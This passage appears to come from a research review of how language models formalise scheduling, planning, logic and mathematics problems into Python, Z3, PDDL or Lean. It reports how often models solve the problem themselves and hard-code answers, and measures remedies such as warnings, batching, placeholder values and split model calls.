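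One result suggests that working through an example may help a model write code that runs. Chains of thought with no solver-like behaviour led to correct programs 9 percentage points less often than the others, mainly because 25% of their programs crashed, compared with 12% of the others. Among programs that ran, the gap was 4 points and could be due to chance.

The formal language mattered more. With GPT-OSS and Qwen taken together, solver-like behaviour made up a larger share of the chain of thought in Python than in Z3 or PDDL on every dataset. The difference was 20 percentage points on the meeting problems, 16 on BlocksWorld, 6 on calendar scheduling and 3 on the logic grids. With Z3, the model can state the rules for a valid itinerary and leave the order of the friends to the solver. In Python, it has to design a search over those orders, and it often begins by trying some itself. The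 BlocksWorld figure is less certain because the PDDL prompt included a formal description of the starting and goal arrangements and the Python prompt did not.

Asking for Z3 can remedy this, but it can also lower accuracy. Qwen solved 95% of the logic grids in Python but 59% in Z3, where many of its programs failed because they called functions that do not exist.

Having the model write a program that generates the formal description may also discourage it from solving the problem first. Jiang and colleagues found that when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this for planning problems, its reasoning stayed short however large the problem was. That would be unlikely if the model had been working out the plans itself.

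### Warnings and batches

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to solve the problem. Amonkar and colleagues tried two warnings, each with an example of what to avoid. In one example, about Weng's babysitting wages, calculating 12/60 = 0.2 in the chain of thought counts as solving, but planning to divide the hourly rate by 60 and multiply by the minutes does not.

The warnings reduced the solver-like share of the chain of thought from 20% to between 14% and 15% and left accuracy unchanged. Most chains of thought still contained some solving. With one warning, GPT-OSS's hard-coded meeting programs fell from 40 to 0, but its partly fixed programs rose from 11 to 15. With the other, hard-coded programs fell to 1 and partly fixed programs to 7. In some cases the model no longer printed its itinerary but still wrote its chosen order of friends into the program.

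Batching puts several problems in one prompt and asks for a separate program for each. The model can design the formal description once but would have to solve each problem separately, so solving takes more work relative to formalizing. With five problems per prompt, solver-like tokens per problem fell by 62% and reasoning tokens as a whole fell by 61%, so the share of reasoning that went to solving hardly changed.

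Batching also lowered accuracy by 5.9 points (interval −11.0 to −0.5). Accuracy fell most on the logic grids, by 15 to 26 points. But on calendar and meeting problems in Python, GPT-OSS was slightly more accurate with batches of two, five or ten than with single problems.

### Hiding the values until the program runs

Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, day, time, duration and place in the calendar and meeting problems with a placeholder, so that a model had no actual values to test. For example, a model might have to schedule a meeting of length D1 on Day1, between T3 and T5, when Person2 is busy from T3 to T2 and from T4 to T6.

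The program receives the values only when it runs, from a table that maps, for example, T3 to 9:00 and D1 to 30 minutes. The numbers in the placeholder names are shuffled, so the model can't tell whether T2 is earlier than T4 and can't find the free slot itself, but it can still write a program that will. Unlike chain-of-abstraction and AbstRaL, which train models to reason with placeholders, this method needs only a change to the prompt and to how the program runs.

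Solver-like tokens fell by 97%, from 2,820 to 78 per problem, and the share of chains of thought with any solver-like behaviour fell from 94% to 15%. The true reduction may be larger, because Gemma tended to label too many paragraphs with placeholders as solver-like. On the same problems, the two warnings had cut solver-like tokens by only 32% and 18%.

Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +5.9. This is too uncertain to count as a gain, but it makes a loss of more than about half a point unlikely. It is also better evidence that solving first is unnecessary on these problems than the comparison between attempts, because the researchers removed the behaviour and measured the effect on accuracy.

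The largest improvement was for GPT-OSS on the meeting problems in Python, from 66% to 82%. On 13 of the 28 problems that it newly got right, its earlier program had reused an answer the model had already worked out.

The method does not always shorten the reasoning. GPT-OSS's reasoning became 31% shorter, but Qwen's grew by 54%, and more than tripled on calendar scheduling. In the longest examples the researchers read, Qwen's reasoning covered problems that hidden values might cause, such as a meeting that ends at 24:00. Hiding the values reliably prevents hard-coded answers, but it may lengthen the reasoning.

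It also does not remove translation errors. A model that confuses the start of a meeting with its end can make the same mistake with T4 and T6.

The researchers tested placeholders with only two models and two datasets, and each model attempted each problem once. The method also needs problems whose values can be separated from their structure. A logic grid doesn't qualify, because the model can still solve the puzzle after Eric is changed to Person1 in every clue. Finding and replacing the values beforehand is easy when problems follow a template, but for a request in someone's own words, a person or another model would have to do it, and either could miss a value.

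### Guessed answers in Lean

Models show a similar tendency when they translate mathematics into Lean. A Lean theorem has to be a statement, but many competition problems are questions, such as which n satisfies 4^n = 64². A model can translate this faithfully as the claim that exactly one such n exists, or it can work out that n is 6 and put the answer in the statement.

Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Sage*, tested this on 300 competition problems with the model Qwen3.6-27B. When the model translated each problem in one go, it wrote its own answer into the statement for 72.6% of the questions whose translations Lean accepted as well formed. Of these 158 statements, 73 had the wrong answer. Lean accepted them because at this stage it checks only whether a statement is well formed, not whether it is true.

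A wrong guess is less dangerous in Lean than in a hard-coded program, because it makes the statement false and nobody can prove a false statement. It still wastes the effort of anyone who tries, and it can spoil a collection of statements meant for training. If the guess is right and someone proves the statement, the answer is fully verified, which a hard-coded program doesn't provide.

As with scheduling, explicitly telling the model not to solve the problem helped only a little, reducing the share with supplied answers from 72.6% to 63.0%. Splitting the work into separate model calls, so that one call turns the question into a claim before another writes any Lean, reduced the share to 1.0%. In both studies, changing what the model sees or has to do at each step worked far better than telling it to behave differently.

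The split lowered the share of translations that Lean accepted and a judging model approved from 40.0% to 29.7%. But the judge was biased towards statements that include an answer, and 72% of its rejections of the split version cited the lack of one. The share that passed both checks without a supplied answer rose from 11.3% to 29.7%.

### When the model can overrule the program

Some models run Python in the middle of their reasoning and continue after seeing the result. These models also often solve the problem before writing the code. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on solutions that used Python. They report that 68.2% of the model's code only checked results it had already worked out in words, although another passage of the paper gives 82.4%.

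They trained a second version on 30 solutions to which they had added hints by hand, such as a hint to use Python where the model had begun a long manual calculation. The share of code that only checked earlier results fell to 48.9%. Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 81.3%, compared with 81.8% for the first version, and on one set the second version used 40% to 50% fewer tokens. The first version's extra checks seem to have added little, although checking an answer with code can be worthwhile.

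A model that sees the program's result can also reject it. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the task is to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model's program correctly returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in its own reasoning and answered 18. Cases like this made up at least 15% of the errors in every pairing of the four models and four datasets tested.

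Xu and colleagues reduced these errors by measuring the model's confidence in its code from the probabilities it gave each token. If confidence was high, the system prompted the model to accept the result, and otherwise to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points, depending on the model.

When the program runs, formalise-then-solve systems such as Logic-LM avoid this failure by using the solver's output as the answer. However, the model then cannot reject an obviously wrong result.
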